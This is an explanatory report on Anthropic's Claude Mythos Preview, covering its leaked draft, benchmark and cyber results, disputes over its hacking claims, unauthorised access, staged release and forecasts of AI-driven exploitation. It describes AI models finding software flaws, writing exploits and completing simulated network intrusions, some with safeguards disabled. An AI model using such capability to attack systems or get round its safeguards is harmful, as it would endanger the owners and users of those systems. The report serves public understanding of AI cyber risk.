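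Anthropic had also claimed in the draft that the model scored dramatically higher than Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, made the scores public.

| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software engineering problems | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work in a computer's command line | 65.4% | 82% |
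| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.3% | 94.5% |
| USAMO 2026 | Mathematical olympiad proofs | 42.3% | 97.6% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known security flaws from a description | 0.67 | 0.83 |

"Dramatically higher" is fair for coding and mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, the failure rate fell by about two thirds. Anthropic also checked whether Mythos Preview had memorised solutions from its training data, and found that removing the suspicious problems narrowed its lead by at most 3.5 percentage points. The science score rose only slightly, partly because Opus 4.6's score was already high. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached 94.3%.

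The CyberGym gain may be smaller than it looked in April. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), used an updated score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts the gain from 16 points to 9. Epoch AI also suspected that the best models were close to the highest score the test allows, which would make the test a poor measure of the gap between them.

Anthropic gave defenders access first, as it had written in the draft, and its terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work. According to The Decoder, the draft described gradually widening access through the Claude API, but in April Anthropic ruled out general release of this model. The company may have become more cautious in the weeks between, or it may always have intended the wider release for a successor.

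### Did the leak force Anthropic's hand?

Anthropic had planned the early access programme before the leak. The draft, last edited on 13 March, already contained the plan. On 7 April, less than two weeks after the leak, Anthropic wrote that many partners had been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic's own staff had been using an early version since 24 February, according to the system card.

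Anthropic's later explanation is consistent with this. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model's skill at turning flaws into working attacks was one of the main reasons for the restricted release. Because they work at Anthropic and wrote this in May, their statement would not prove much on its own, but the draft contained a similar argument before anyone outside the company was supposed to read it.

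Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic had warned the US government before the leak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, wrote on 10 April that the company had done so at least a month earlier. She attributed this to Axios, whose 29 March article did not say when the warnings began, so the timing is uncertain.

No public source gives the launch date that Anthropic originally planned, so it is unknown whether the leak changed it. Recruiting eleven large organisations and preparing the test results probably took much longer than twelve days, so Anthropic was presumably already preparing a spring launch. The results include an olympiad held on 21 and 22 March, so Anthropic was still testing the model in late March. The leak could have brought the launch forward by a few days or weeks, or made no difference.

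Anthropic corrected the system card the day after publishing it, fixing two misspelt model names and removing a quotation from the wrong model. These mistakes are a weak sign of haste, because a document of more than 200 pages would probably contain a few anyway.

### The dispute over the hacking claims

Anthropic now had to support the draft's claim that the model was far ahead of all others in cybersecurity. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) described several flaws the model had found, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The paper reported that the model had found thousands of other serious flaws, but it withheld the details because developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws and publishing them would have helped attackers.

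The company's researchers admitted that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. They published hashes (digital fingerprints) of some of the unreleased reports so that readers can later confirm that Anthropic had the reports in April. The figure of "thousands" was also partly an extrapolation. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and Anthropic assumed that the rest were of similar quality.

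Its most striking comparison concerned Firefox. Opus 4.6 had written working code to exploit known flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. However, Anthropic disclosed that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, and that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally contains an attack. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two bugs. It could exploit four different bugs in total, against one for Opus 4.6. The improvement is real, but much smaller than the difference between 181 and two suggests.

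The security company AISLE raised a different doubt when it found that small models that anyone can download could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. But as Nolan explained, AISLE's researchers already knew which code contained the bugs and gave the models only that code. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told her that the difficult part is finding the weak point among millions of lines and confirming that an attack works. AISLE showed that small models can recognise a flaw when given the right code, which is useful to know but a much easier task.

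The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided the best independent evidence in April. It had built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

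Results from software developers were mixed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped 271 security fixes in its April release with the model's help, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reported that this was over ten times what a comparable scan with an earlier Opus model had found. Because Mozilla repaired the flaws itself, the evidence for them does not come from Anthropic alone. But in curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools.

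Epoch AI reconciled these findings convincingly by treating finding a flaw and building an exploit as separate skills. Mythos Preview was clearly much better at building exploits. Epoch AI estimated that the model's overall cyber score was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure because Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

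Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But the AISI and Mozilla results show that the claims had substance.

### The unauthorised access in April

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, based on documents and one unnamed source, that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. According to The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*, Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity, and Anthropic was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems.

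This was a more serious failure than the March leak, because people with access to the model could ask it to search a program for flaws and write an exploit, while people who read the draft only learned what Anthropic thought its model could do. However, Anthropic can cut off a user's access, whereas it could not recall copies of the draft. Access also does not give users the model's weights, which they would need to run it independently.

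### From restricted preview to general release

Anthropic first tested new cyber safeguards on a weaker model, Opus 4.7, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. On 2 June it extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built.

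A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public. According to its system card, this was a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards covering areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 had some of these removed and was available only to trusted partners. Anthropic kept to its statement that it would not generally release Mythos Preview, but the public got a more capable successor nine weeks after the announcement.

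The change of position within a week is hard to explain fully. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Nolan that the company had become more confident in its safeguards, but conceded that they might block some harmless requests. Perhaps Anthropic decided that strong but imprecise safeguards were good enough for a release, since Opus 4.8 would answer most of the blocked requests. It also had a commercial reason to move quickly, because it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before.

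Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. This fits the draft's plan to make the model more efficient before a wider release, although a lower price does not prove that it was cheaper to run.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic kept the two-part arrangement in later versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced a generally available Fable 5.2 and a Mythos 5.2 that cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations could apply to use.

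### The forecast of a wave

The draft's most important prediction was that more models like Mythos would follow and would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The first half has come true. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Unlike the network Mythos Preview beat in April, this one was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

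These results far exceeded Mythos Preview's and came only eight months after its announcement. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

Models that anyone can download matter more for the danger described in the draft, because their developers cannot cut off a criminal's access. In April Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, predicted that such models would catch up at finding bugs within about six months, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) suggests that he was roughly right, since six to seven months before mid-October is March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. But Epoch's estimate is for the general gap, and Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the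 trend, so downloadable models may have needed longer to match it at building exploits.

The second half of the prediction is harder to judge. AISI's December test again had no active defenders, so it cannot show whether attackers are now outpacing defenders. Project Glasswing gives some reason for concern. By June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. This backlog gives attackers more time to use any flaws they discover for themselves.
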